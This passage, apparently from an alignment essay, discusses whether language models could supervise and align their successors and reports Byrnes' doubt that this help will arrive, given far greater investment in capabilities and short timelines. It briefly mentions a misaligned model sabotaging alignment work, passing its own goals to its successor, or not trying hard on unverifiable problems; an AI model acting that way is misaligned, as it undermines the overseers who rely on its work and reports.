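Language models could also help indirectly, by building and supervising their successors. A trustworthy model could monitor a new kind of agent, check its work, or run the experiments needed to retune a safety technique. Aligning language models is therefore useful even if a different kind of system replaces them, since a misaligned model could sabotage this work or pass its own goals on to the next system. The model would also have to try hard on problems where nobody can easily check the answer, and report when it had failed. A model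 that did this well would probably also be better at making the new system more powerful.

Byrnes doubts that this help will arrive. He expects people to discover the next paradigm, with language models as a useful research tool. Capable people could already be working on making reinforcement learning agents safe, but he estimates that perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making them more powerful. He sees no reason for that to change when language models do the research. And if only 30 person-years separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, a company with 60 researchers would have about six months to rerun the old experiments, or less if AI sped up its work.
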